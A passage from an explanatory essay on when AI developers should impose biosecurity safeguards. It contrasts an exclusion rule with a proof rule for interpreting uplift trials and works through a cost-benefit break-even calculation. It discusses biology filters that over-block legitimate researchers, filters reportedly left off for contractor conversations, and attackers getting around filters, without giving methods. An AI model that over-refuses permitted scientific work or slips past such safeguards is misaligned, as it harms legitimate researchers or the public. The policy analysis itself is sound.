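| 1.1 to 1.5 (invented) | Safeguards | No safeguards |
| 2.2 to 4.1 (invented) | Safeguards | Safeguards |

The two rules give opposite answers for the Active Site trial because its interval includes both no effect and a doubling. The third row shows that the exclusion rule isn't always stricter. A very large trial can prove even an uplift that is too small to matter, and the proof rule would then require safeguards.

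The exclusion rule also depends on what counts as a large increase, so a developer that sets this limit after seeing the result can get whichever answer it prefers. The Active Site interval excludes ratios of both 2.8 and 5, so a developer using either limit would not have needed safeguards on this evidence, which applies to the models of mid-2025. In percentage points, the interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +7. That excludes the 10-point rise in Righetti's scenario, though his scenario concerned a harder and more complete task.

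The proof rule gives developers a reason to run small trials. A developer that tests ten people per arm will almost never prove a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, even if it is real. Under the exclusion rule, the same developer has to add safeguards or pay for a larger trial, so the burden of uncertainty falls on the company that can reduce it.

Taken literally, though, the exclusion rule would require safeguards on nearly every model. Even a chatbot from 2019 would need them if it were tested in a ten-person trial, because a trial that small could not rule out a doubling. Benchmarks are still enough to show that models that weak don't need safeguards.

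Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes a version of the exclusion rule. Stricter safeguards apply if a model reaches a threshold, or if Anthropic has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Opus 4, with a ratio under 2.8, got the stricter safeguards under the second condition. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, quote the company calling this step "precautionary and provisional".

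Sceptics object to basing policy on weak tests. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues for more precise threat models and for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions, rather than requirements to run assessments that lack rigour. Better trials would help under either rule. But until those trials are done, a developer has to release the model with or without safeguards, and releasing it without safeguards also relies on the weak tests.

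### What each mistake costs

If a developer wrongly leaves out safeguards, people may die in an attack that the safeguards would have prevented, whereas needless safeguards mostly hinder legitimate users. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use, its filters sent almost all biology questions to an older model. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, Anthropic later rewrote the filters' rules and cut these handovers by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the older model, which left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional research or drug development. Anthropic planned to give vetted researchers access separately.

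Even an accurate filter blocks far more scientists than attackers, because there are many more scientists. Suppose a million people ask a model advanced biology questions and ten of them are planning an attack. A filter that blocks nine of the ten, and wrongly blocks 1% of everybody else, will block about 10,000 legitimate users, or about 1,100 for every attacker it blocks. Some of those users may be working on vaccines, so needless safeguards can also lead to deaths.

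Comparing the costs gives a break-even point. Safeguards are worth having if

probability that the model is dangerous × extra harm if it is × share of that harm the safeguards prevent > cost of the safeguards.

Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths in his scenario at about $100 billion a year. Suppose safeguards would prevent half of that harm. If they cost society $1 billion a year in lost research and inconvenience, they are worthwhile if the chance that the model gives the uplift in his scenario is more than 2%. If they cost $10 billion, the chance has to exceed 20%. If the harm is a tenth of Righetti's estimate, the $1 billion safeguards are worthwhile only if the chance exceeds 20%, and the $10 billion ones aren't worthwhile even if the uplift is certain.

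By these break-even points, the exclusion rule is the better choice when safeguards impose little burden and the possible harm is enormous. The proof rule is far from weighing that burden against the harm. A trial with low power can fail to find a significant effect while leaving a 40% chance that AI doubles the odds of success, and a developer following the proof rule would ignore that chance. It is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence before adopting safeguards that shut out a whole field of research.

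The share of harm prevented also depends on whether the safeguards are running. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its biological filters had not covered its contractors' conversations for eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Attackers may also get around a filter or use another company's model. If safeguards prevent 5% of the harm instead of 50%, the break-even chance for the $1 billion version rises from 2% to 20%.

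A developer can reduce the harm from a false alarm by matching safeguards to the evidence. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on which obstacles a model has lowered. Anthropic has already restricted some advanced biology in Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, although it didn't think either model had crossed CB-2. It also releases the same model in two forms, Fable for the public and Mythos, with looser restrictions, for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's newest model keeps this arrangement. For a virologist, the harm from a false alarm then depends largely on how long the vetting takes.
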